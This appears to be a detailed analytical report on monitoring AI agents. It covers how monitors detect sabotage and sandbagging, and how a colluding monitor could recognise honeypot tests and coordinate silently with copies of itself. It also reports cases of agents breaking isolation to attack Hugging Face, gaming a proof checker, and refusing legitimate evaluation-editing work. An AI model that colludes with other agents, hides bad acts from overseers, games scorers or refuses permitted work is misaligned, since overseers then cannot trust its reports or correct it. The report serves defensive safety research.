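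In its MALT study, METR hid the chain of thought from the monitors to test how much it helped them. Without it, the monitors were worse at detecting sandbagging but about as good at detecting reward hacking, although METR had few cases of reward hacking with visible reasoning. A reward hack still shows in the code when the reasoning is hidden, whereas the reasoning may contain the only sign that a sandbagging agent failed on purpose.

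METR also had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning to make it shorter or vaguer, or to mix languages. This had little effect on the monitors' performance. But the rewriting mostly disguised what the agents had written, and an agent that never wrote down its plan would be harder to catch.

OpenAI's Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and at working without one. If that trend continues, less readable reasoning will probably affect monitors unevenly. A strong monitor can make up for some of the loss by working out what a code edit does from the edit itself, which a weak monitor often cannot do. Neither monitor can recover an intention that only the reasoning would have revealed. The strong monitor's lead could therefore grow on code, while both monitors miss almost all instances of some kinds of deliberate underperformance.

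Training may be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method needs no examples labelled as good or bad, and it doesn't use a monitor in training, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. It recovered useful evidence from models whose reasoning had become compressed or obfuscated, and in some cases made the reasoning more informative than it originally was.

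The researchers built those models just for the experiment. They have not shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents or survive further training. If the method works more widely, it should help weak monitors most, because they depend more on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

### AI analysts on the Hugging Face transcripts

Benchmarks such as MALT use shorter, tidier questions than those investigators faced after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents.

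The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Routine monitoring should be far cheaper, since ordinary sessions are shorter and a monitor doesn't need to analyse each one repeatedly. But even at a hundredth of the price, a company would pay about $60,000 a week to monitor 20,000 weekly sessions.

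The AI analysts were not very reliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Checking their work was hard because the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings.

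They were also too charitable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the first analyst did not clearly report this as malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were organising the attack.

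METR saw no evidence that either analyst was lying, so this looks like an honest failure of judgement. It lowers q when an agent has written a plausible justification for what it did. Reading the agent's chain of thought can help a monitor detect a plan, but it can also lead the monitor to judge that the plan was reasonable.

METR's report says the investigation was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analyst, so for those transcripts the analyst was an untrusted monitor in the strictest sense. METR also worried that reading about so much cooperation between agents could make an analyst more inclined to collude.

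Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, considers the analysts about as capable as the agents in the incident, but the analysts still missed things that a careful person would have caught. Making the monitor as capable as the agent does not by itself bring q close to 100%, at least on material this long and confusing.

In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, a column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) concludes that using AI to counter AI got a real test and fell short. That seems too harsh, because the alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread, and the AI analysts' work led to a detailed account of a very complicated event.

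A planned test at Anthropic also shows the value of keeping people involved. Anthropic tried its pre-deployment audit on three models that acted as saboteurs, and its automated auditor identified only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that the automated system had scored highest for concerning behaviour. A company that reads only an auditor's final report would lose the benefit of the transcripts it flags.

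### Why related models miss the same things

The charitable readings may be partly due to the similarity between analyst and agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content that doesn't appear to be theirs. A model can infer authorship from the format, for instance when an action appears in one of its own earlier turns. The effect is strongest when the model acts and rates the action in the same turn.

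This supports the usual practice of sending a transcript to a monitor in a fresh session. It also suggests that some tests overstate how well monitors perform. The bias is often much weaker when the model did not produce the text, so a monitor may do better on stored transcripts than when it checks its own work. Anthropic's self-preference test, which stated the author, may not detect a bias that depends on format.

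A model can also be too lenient towards other models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarly models err, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on being right or wrong in 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree in 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5:

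similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full measure also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model outscored the small Qwen model, 51% to 41%.

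The effect was generally stronger for small judges, possibly because their limited knowledge makes them rely more on whether an answer resembles their own. A small trusted monitor may therefore be less independent of the agent it checks than its supporters might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes on a larger scale, using answers from two public leaderboards, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

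| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if one company made both models | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | about 13 points | 5 points |

The last row adds up the regression's estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

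Misconceptions shared by an agent and its monitor are most damaging when the agent causes harm by accident. Suppose an agent makes 100 honest mistakes, and a monitor of similar ability would normally misjudge 15 cases out of 100. If the two models share enough misconceptions that the monitor misjudges 40 of these mistakes, it catches only 60 instead of 85. Deliberate sabotage is different, because the agent recognizes the act as harmful and a similar monitor may well recognize it too. But the same actions may also look innocent to both models.

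Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models, whose correct answers look wrong to them. If this carries over to monitoring, a weak trusted monitor would miss sabotage and also raise false alarms about good work it doesn't understand. Those false alarms would push a company to raise its threshold, which would lower p further.

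### Does another company's model help?

Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even between models with different makers and designs. As models improve, an honest strong monitor should make fewer errors, but the agent will probably share a larger fraction of them. Both studies tested models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from agent transcripts, so the trend may be weaker for current monitors.

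Using a monitor from another company should still help a little. On the Helm leaderboard, a shared developer raises the rate of shared wrong answers by only 2 points, so switching would leave nearly all of the overlap. The benefit looks larger on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared developer adds 7 points and a shared underlying design adds another 8. A developer looking for an independent monitor therefore has reason to consider how the model was built as well as who built it, and would ideally compare the monitor's mistakes with those of the model it watches.

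MALT weakly suggests that using a monitor from a different company than the monitored model works in practice. The sandbagging transcripts all came from a Claude model, and the best monitor was OpenAI's GPT-5, while monitors based on Claude did poorly. METR suspects that its prompt didn't suit the Claude monitors. They may also have been lenient towards a related model, but the comparison can't establish this, since GPT-5 may simply have been the better monitor.

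Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a company's models can audit one another faithfully. A useful comparison would test two monitors of similar ability, one related to the agent and one not, on the same transcripts and at the same false-alarm rate. It would also need agents as capable as the monitors, because a much stronger monitor may catch nearly everything whether or not it is related to the agent.

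## Whether models can tell planted tests from real cases

A monitor that passes all its honeypots may be honest, or it may be a colluder that recognised them. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty the more often a colluder would recognise the tests.

### What ten passes are worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its monitor is a colluder. It plants ten acts of sabotage, and the monitor reports all ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an honest monitor always reports a planted act, while a colluder reports it only when it recognises the test, which happens with probability r. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule gives

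chance of collusion after ten passes = 0.2r¹⁰ / (0.2r¹⁰ + 0.8)

| Share of tests a colluder recognises | Chance of collusion after ten passes | Passes needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 31 |
| 99% | 18% | 320 |

A colluding monitor that recognises half of the planted tests would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes nearly rule it out. If it recognises 99% of them, it would pass all ten about 90% of the time, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the result.

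The difference can change which monitor the developer should use. If a trusted monitor catches 80% of bad acts and an honest untrusted one catches 91%, the two perform equally well when the chance of collusion is 12%. The developer should therefore use the untrusted monitor if that chance is 8%, but the trusted one if it is 18%. If the trusted monitor catches far fewer bad acts, the untrusted one is better even at the original 20%, so the choice doesn't depend on the tests. The developer would still need the tests before giving its agents wider permissions based on the monitor's clean reports.

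In practice, honest monitors also miss some planted acts, so a failed test is ambiguous. Suppose both kinds of monitor can spot 90% of planted acts, and the colluder recognises 90% of the tests. The honest monitor then fails to report 10% of the acts and the colluder 19%. If the chance of collusion was 20% beforehand, a single miss raises it to 32%, which is a reason to investigate but far from proof.

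The bigger problem is that tests are rarely independent. A developer may have written all of them with the same older model, or every planted transcript may be shorter than a normal session. A monitor that notices the shared feature recognises every test. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises them all and a 10% chance that it recognises none, ten passes are no stronger evidence against collusion than one, and the chance of collusion is still 18%.

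In a milder case, a colluder has a 50% chance of noticing the feature the tests share, which lets it recognise all of them. Otherwise, it recognises each test with 80% probability. Its average recognition rate is 90%, as in the middle row of the table, but ten passes leave a 12% chance of collusion instead of 8%. More tests would never bring that chance below 11%, whereas a hundred independent tests would have reduced it to less than 0.001%.

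A model can also pass planted tests without recognising them, if the tests lack the condition that triggers its harmful behaviour. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

### When a model mistakes real cases for tests

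A colluding monitor that isn't sure what it is looking at will sometimes take a real session for a planted one and report it. If it does this with a share f of the real bad acts it spots, the average catch rate in the simple model is no longer (1 − c)q but

(1 − c)q + cfq

With q = 0.85, c = 0.30 and f = 0.50, the catch rate rises from 60% to 72%. Even a monitor that was certain to be a colluder would catch 43% of bad acts, more than the 30% the trusted monitor catches in the same example.

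The number of times a model writes "this is a test" means little by itself. A monitor that treated every session as a test would pass every honeypot, and its record would prove nothing about its intentions, but it would also report every real bad act it found. The worrying monitor is one that can tell planted cases from real ones, so a developer needs to know how well it does this.

A developer can plant more tests to make it less useful for a colluding monitor to tell tests from real cases. Suppose that two of the company's 20,000 weekly sessions contain real sabotage and the company adds 200 planted ones. The monitor recognises 90% of the planted sessions and mistakes 10% of the real ones for tests. The bad sessions it takes to be real will then include 20 planted ones and, on average, 1.8 real ones. If it stays silent on these, more than nine in ten of the sessions it fails to report will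 be tests, where the company can see the failure. The monitor would be less likely to be exposed if it reported nearly everything.

This kind of deterrence takes little human effort, because software can keep a record of which transcripts are planted and no person has to read them. But it works only on a monitor whose behaviour depends on the chance of getting caught, which may not be true of AI models. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Similarly, a monitor that thinks nothing is at stake might read less carefully.

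### How well models separate the two

In 2025, Joe Needham and four co-authors made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked which were tests. The best AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks tests above real transcripts, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, the kind that monitors of coding agents read.

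Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and UK AISI, used newer models and newer material in September 2026. Their set has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including coding sessions that users had published. Each model read a transcript and then answered up to five either-or questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

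Across twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Part of Anthropic's rise may be due to size, since Opus models are much larger than Haiku models. Google's rise from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is better evidence of progress between generations. The study did not include Mythos Preview or later models.

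If scores for planted and real cases follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimates of catch rates, AUROC shows what a colluder would have to give up to pass its tests.

| AUROC | Real cases mistaken for tests if it recognises 90% of tests | If it recognises 99% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 61% | 91% |
| 0.89 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 17% |

A colluding monitor as discerning as Opus 4.6 could pass 90% of honeypots only by also reporting about a third of the real bad acts it spotted. To have a good chance of passing ten in a row, it would need to recognise about 99% of honeypots, and it would then report most real bad acts too. On these numbers, a clean record is still useful, mostly because it limits how much a colluder could have been hiding. At a score of 0.95, the limit is much looser, and by 0.99 a monitor can pass nearly every test while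 leaving most real cases unreported.

Models seem to mistake a lot of real work for tests. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues had six models judge transcripts based on real coding sessions, and on average the models answered "test" about half the time. The question itself may have made them more likely to suspect a test. AUROC is less sensitive to this effect, because it doesn't change if the question raises suspicion equally for tests and real sessions.

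Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, and found that the fixed set Needham had used could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. But the limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and a colluding model would have an obvious reason to play down what it can recognise.

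Li and colleagues also found that a transcript's realism score varied with the model that wrote it, a clue that could easily appear in a set of honeypots. All six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts, when it should have explained none. A developer that writes its planted transcripts with one model and runs another as its agent may give the monitor a similar clue. Anthropic's planted sabotage for its Opus 4.5 monitor had this weakness, because older Claude models had generated much of it.

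None of the models in these two studies was working as a monitor. Reading a finished transcript is close to a monitor's job, but the models had to judge whether the agent in the transcript was being tested, while a monitor has to judge whether it is being tested itself. The answers to these two questions can differ. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, but the break-in was real, so a monitor reading their sessions would have been dealing with a real case. A developer can also test a monitor by editing sabotage into the log of an agent that was doing ordinary work.

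Anthropic put Mythos Preview in the monitor's role, as it had with Opus 4.6, and again saw nothing concerning in a small sample. It describes the scenarios as model-generated and probably not very realistic, and its risk update doesn't report how often the model recognised them as tests. Without that figure, a developer can't tell which row of the first table applies.

### Spoken and unspoken recognition

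Recognition is easiest to detect when a model mentions it. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But Apollo found that models without written reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though they did not obviously behave as if they were unaware. A low rate of mentions can therefore mean that a model suspected a test without saying so.

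In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company, giving the models opportunities to sabotage safety work. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models differed sharply in how often they mentioned tests.

| | Mentioned a possible test, no written reasoning | Mentioned a possible test, with written reasoning |
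|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

When the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at telling test sessions from real ones, and slightly better in some comparisons. A developer that tracked only how often the models mentioned a test would wrongly conclude that awareness had fallen by half from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

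Some researchers instead use linear probes to look for recognition in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from probes on four model families that the signal follows a power law in model size, so each doubling in size multiplies the signal by about the same factor. If that held generally, developers could predict how quickly their honeypots would lose value.

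Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, disputes this. Manek argues that the earlier work had too few sizes per family to show a dip, and so tested 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek built each probe from 203 pairs of test and real-use prompts by taking the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds.

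| Family | Probe AUROC, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

Neither family shows a smooth rise, and the larger Gemma models did worse than the smallest. The signal was strongest near the end of processing in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but near the beginning in the two largest Qwen models. A developer who reused a probe from an older model without looking for the signal again might wrongly conclude that the awareness had disappeared.

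The two studies used different generations of open-weight models, so both could be right about the ones they tested. Those models are weaker than the agents companies now need to monitor, and Li and colleagues' results for commercial models suggest an upward trend in test recognition. It seems reasonable to expect newer commercial models to recognise more tests, but a developer can't use a formula to work out how many.

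Manek also found that the probes usually separated the prompts better than the models did when asked. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own answers were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Asking a model can therefore understate what it has detected. However, a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

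A developer can test whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing it and seeing what changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, inhibiting the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness and then repeating its behavioural tests. Some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Evaluation awareness had therefore made some of the model's results look better, but apparently had little effect on those in the categories closest to collusion. Anthropic cautions that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only in realistic situations.

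A similar experiment on a monitor would test for collusion more directly than collecting more passing results on planted tests. The developer would suppress the monitor's awareness of tests and have it read the same planted transcripts again. An honest monitor should report about as many as before, unless the intervention damages its general ability. If the monitor reported less sabotage but reviewed ordinary code as well as before, the developer would have good reason to suspect it of colluding.

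### The dispute over honeypot evidence

The specialists interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed on whether evidence from misalignment honeypots is meaningful. UK AISI explains that the answer affects how much current alignment tests can be relied on when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. It also affects how much a developer can rely on a monitor when it flags nothing.

Honeypots are worth taking seriously partly because models still fail them. Taylor includes spontaneous bad behaviour on honeypots among the kinds of deliberate misbehaviour that people can usually catch. A model that always recognised tests, and behaved well whenever it did, would not provide such evidence. Anthropic also observed only modest changes when it suppressed models' awareness of being tested, which suggests that the models were not mainly putting on good behaviour for the tests.

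The sceptical argument, which METR has already made to Anthropic, is about models that pass the tests. Souly and colleagues accept that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. A test can rule out such a model only if it makes the model that confident, which should be harder with more capable models.

A model that misbehaves in a scenario it believes is simulated might still behave well in a real case. Sceptics who discount passes because a scenario is unrealistic should therefore discount some failures too.

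Much of the disagreement is about r, the share of tests a colluder would recognise. Two people who start with a 20% suspicion that a model is colluding, and see it pass the same ten tests, can end up at 0.02% or 18% depending only on their estimates of r. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable the tests are alongside every safety result. This would narrow the dispute for ordinary models, whose answers about what they recognise are probably sincere. It would do less to persuade someone who thinks a model may be hiding that it recognises tests. That person would want evidence from activations or from tests realistic enough to leave few clues.

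### Tests built from real work

Taylor and his co-authors prioritise research on production-realistic evaluations, which closely resemble a model's everyday use. Souly and colleagues built some from UK AISI's use of Claude Code. They logged their colleagues' sessions, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran those tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test.

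Most of the models did worse than chance. The best, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which on pairs like these is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.62. Under the bell-curve assumption, a colluding monitor with this level of accuracy could pass 90% of its tests only by also reporting about 80% of the real bad acts it spotted. Passing tests this realistic would therefore be strong evidence that a monitor reports most of the real bad acts it spots.

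The result did not carry over to the scenarios that mattered most, in which the simulated work included opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models could again tell these scenarios from ordinary sessions, and their reasoning often mentioned how sensitive the situation was. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment. Clues in the task may be unavoidable, but they are less damaging if real work contains them too, because a model that becomes suspicious whenever the stakes are high will also be suspicious during real high-stakes work.

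Tests of monitors are easier to disguise than tests of agents. Sabotage in a transcript suggests that somebody planted it, but real cases contain sabotage too, so its presence doesn't help a colluding monitor tell them apart. A monitor also reads a finished record, so the developer can take a real session and change the few lines that make it harmful, without having to simulate a user or a working computer. The remaining clues are in those lines, which may be clumsier than a capable agent's own sabotage or differ in style from the rest of the session.

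The original author's style is hard to remove from a transcript. OpenAI researchers proposed making realistic tests by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine of the final messages, but the original author still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in scores however many they replaced, perhaps because the earlier messages still carried its style. They recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test.

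The equivalent for a monitor is to plant sabotage in the sessions of the agent it actually watches, ideally sabotage written by that agent, but the agent may refuse to help. When one of the UK AISI researchers wanted to edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use, Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, and Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

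Outside testers also seldom have the data they need to build realistic tests. Li and colleagues used public transcripts, which they say are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. UK AISI could use its own staff's sessions, but these don't show what agents do inside an AI company. The developer is best placed to build realistic tests of its monitor, but its claims about the monitor are also the ones that most need checking.

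Anthropic's automated auditor can now give the model under test real tools on isolated computers, with copies of the company's own code and records of actual user sessions. Anthropic thinks this makes some of its tests more realistic but has not measured by how much. It relies mainly on watching how Mythos Preview behaves in real internal work, a method it describes as inherently immune to evaluation awareness.

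Comparing an agent's behavior in honeypots with its behavior in real work is a reasonable way to learn about it, provided someone else is watching it reliably. The comparison works less well for a monitor. In a honeypot, the developer knows what the monitor should have reported, but in real work the developer learns about a missed act only if another monitor, a person or the resulting damage reveals it.

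## Whether model instances can coordinate unseen

A colluding monitor has to tell real cases from tests. It and any other monitor that sees the agent's bad act must also have the goal of keeping the act hidden, and must never report it. People who are relaxed about untrusted monitoring think this is a lot to expect of models that have never communicated. Their critics think copies of one model may meet most of these requirements simply because they are copies.

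### What collusion requires

A monitor colludes only if it shares an aim with the agent, or at least prefers that the agent not be caught. The monitor's aim could be as modest as helping a copy of itself pass a test or avoid retraining.

Besides ruling out a planted test, a monitor that would cover for the agent has to see that the act is harmful and judge that the agent did it on purpose. In the invented coding session, a monitor that understands the access-check edit still can't easily tell whether the agent made it on purpose or by mistake. If the monitor covers for a mistake, it risks exposure without helping any sabotage.

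Finally, every instance that notices the coordination has to stay silent. A single monitor makes one such decision per session. With several monitors or many sessions, one honest report may be enough to start an investigation.

The probabilities of these requirements multiply. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has the aim, an 80% chance that it then recognises a given occasion, and a 90% chance that it then stays silent. The chance that it knowingly passes the act is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 22%. So a developer who can't rule out a bad aim can still reduce collusion by making occasions harder to recognise or silence harder to keep up.

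### Why copies may not need a message

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can often coordinate without communicating if one option, called a focal point, stands out to all of them. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win only if their partner named the same side, and 36 chose heads. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

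The information booth at Grand Central is a good meeting place only because each person expects the other to think of it, and that expectation depends on shared background. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

Two copies of a model share far more background than two people from the same town. An agent can predict how its copy would react to an edit by considering how it would react itself. The monitor's choice is also simpler than choosing where to meet a stranger in New York without agreeing on a place, because most sessions get a low suspicion score anyway.

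Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company because it shared a name with the fictional target, though the copies had no contact with one another. Anthropic found these runs by looking for break-ins, so they don't show how often copies agree, and the copies shared a misjudgement rather than a plan. But a shared willingness to overlook something could also arise in separate copies without contact.

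Copies of a model differ in what they have read. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate instances of the model single pieces of output from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely to see signs of a real system. A monitor that lacks the earlier context may therefore judge an act quite differently from the copy that committed it.

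That advantage can disappear when the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on three of the incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Focal points also work less well as the decision gets more complicated. An agent and a monitor may both prefer to avoid detection but disagree about which acts are worth the risk. The agent might attempt something that the monitoring copy, reading the finished transcript with different instructions, considers too obvious to let pass.

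### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were instances of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

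METR often saw agents quickly understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. METR also believes that two agents separately invented the same system of personal mailboxes about five hours apart, which is the closest the investigation comes to evidence of focal points.

The agents also got in one another's way. Some lost track of who was responsible for shared work, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent made a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. The agents kept inventing explicit rules, so they evidently still needed them despite having similar minds.

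METR had its AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score them, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
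| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping their peers or the group | 21 |

Most of the shared aim thus came from the test itself. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they all would have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate how much this training contributed to the shared aim.

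The test does not fully explain how much the agents did for one another. METR saw no sign of agents using the others' work while pursuing only their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early but did so after others urged it to. Like many of these volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it gave up less than it appears.

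More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a person or reporting the activity elsewhere, and none did. Their reasons included that reporting wasn't their job and that they saw no easy way to do it.

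A few agents objected. One called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. Agents sometimes raised their misgivings with other agents, but never with a human.

METR found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Nobody had asked these agents to report on one another either, so it would be a mistake to read their silence as disciplined secrecy. A monitor, by contrast, is asked directly about each transcript. To collude, it has to give a false answer, which is a bigger step than not volunteering the truth.

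The incident is strong evidence that copies will look for one another and pursue a common aim for days, but much weaker evidence about whether they could do so while another model was checking their work. None of the agents was working as a monitor, so the incident can't show whether one would have covered for the others. They also wrote to each other in abbreviated but largely readable English and discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought, which an honest monitor could have read.

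### Agents that reported one another

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they did not all behave the same way. Their instructions prohibited cheating. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and the exploit spread in about 27 minutes through a shared library and private messages. The group had solved 37 problems honestly by then, and it claimed the other 34 with false proofs.

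| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then used it | 5% |
| Warned others or reported it | 24% |
| Never became aware of it | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 (63%) blew the whistle without being told to. If copies of a monitor blew the whistle at the same rate and each decided independently, two that noticed the same act would both stay silent only about 14% of the time.

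The DeepMind agents had more reason to report cheating, because they were competing. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an honest agent lost its chance whenever a cheat finished first. But in the Hugging Face case, a successful trick would have helped nearly everyone on the board. The DeepMind agents also had a feedback system for reporting bugs and concerns, whereas some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to reach a human. The two groups ran on different models too, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Giving agents an obvious place to report misconduct takes so little effort that a developer needn't settle that question first.

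Reports of cheating help only if someone reads them, though. In the DeepMind experiment, no one monitored the feedback channel in real time, and the agents could not remove false proofs or block the cheats. One whistleblower stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity, and another left the simulation.

Copying can also work against collusion. Anthropic's August risk report describes agents that copied one another's refusal to help evade a monitor. But agents that copy refusals may also copy agreement, as the spread of the exploit suggests. Whether agents collude could then depend heavily on what the first few do.

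Anthropic found no coordination in its four break-ins. Each run involved a single instance, and none tried to contact other agents or conceal evidence. This counts against the idea that serious misbehaviour always involves secret coordination between instances. It provides little evidence about whether the models could coordinate, because each instance worked alone.

This finding comes from a search for signs of internet access. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Agents that coordinated without using the internet would not have stood out, and a colluding Claude could have failed to report some that did use it. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to other transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

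Anthropic's reruns of the incidents are more informative about silence. An internal research model broke off its attack when it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on attacking. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

A model this inconsistent would collude unreliably, which fits Anthropic's view that collusion is unlikely. The earlier arithmetic assumed that a colluding model always stays silent, so extra copies don't improve detection. Suppose instead that the model has a 30% chance of being a colluder, but each colluding copy stays silent only some of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that every copy notices the bad act and that honest copies always report it.

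| Copies reading each transcript | At least one reports, if colluders are silent 80% of the time | If colluders are silent 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| 10 | 97% | 73% |

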